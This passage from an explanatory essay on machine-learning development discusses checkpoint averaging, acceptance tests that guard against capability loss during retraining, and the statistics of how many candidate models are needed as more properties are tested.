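*GLiDE* (2026) describes a more cautious use of merging with ancestors. Its developers trained a decision-making model in five short rounds and averaged each update with the earlier ones, giving the newest update half the total weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. Any defect or gain that appeared only in the latest round would enter the average at half strength. Averaging can't restore anything that all the versions have lost.

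### Testing more properties before choosing a model

Developers can also select models on a property they had not been tracking. For example, if they reject every candidate whose Portuguese has declined, that ability is under selection again. This prevents new losses but does not repair old ones, because developers can only choose among the candidates they have.

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that repairs small models after they make mistakes in use. The system accepts a new version only if it gets at most two previously correct answers wrong, and replay normally makes up 10–20% of the training data. In seven test scenarios, the system improved or preserved performance, while simple retraining lost up to 43 points. The system combines several safeguards, so the comparison does not show how much the acceptance test contributed. Each candidate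 version requires a full training run and a full evaluation.

A fixed limit of two errors becomes stricter as the test grows. If a harmless update changes 1% of correct answers to wrong ones by chance, the new version has about a 68% chance of passing a test of 200 questions, but only about a 0.3% chance with 1,000. With the longer test, the system would reject nearly every such update.

Testing more properties also requires more candidates. In the earlier example, each property has a 5% chance of damage in any training run. The table shows how many candidates developers would need for a 90% chance that at least one is undamaged in every tested property.

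| Properties tested | Candidates with no damage in them | Candidates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 3 |
| 20 | 36% | 6 |
| 50 | 8% | 29 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 388 |

Developers can accept small losses instead, as the ABot-ER team did, but they then have to decide how much Portuguese ability to give up for a better coding score. Strict rules also reduce the gain. If eight candidates compete and about five pass a test of ten properties, the best of those five will on average score about 0.4 points lower on the headline metric than the best of all eight. Noise can also make undamaged candidates fail. If each test has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, a candidate with no damage in 50 properties will still fail at least one test 72% of the time.

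No test can include everything that matters. Nobody had a reason to count how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins, for example, until users complained about its verbal habits. Some damage also appears only after the next round of training, as in Sheikh's experiments. Wider tests may indirectly protect some untested properties, as when Guo and colleagues' filter for usefulness also preserved irregular verbs, but developers cannot assume this will happen.

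Developers can estimate what they are missing by measuring some properties without using them to choose a model. Suppose they list 100 properties, pick 20 at random and keep those out of the selection test. If four of the 20 have declined after ten rounds, about a fifth of the listed properties would probably have declined without protection, give or take nine percentage points. The estimate is valid only while the 20 results don't influence which model the developers keep.
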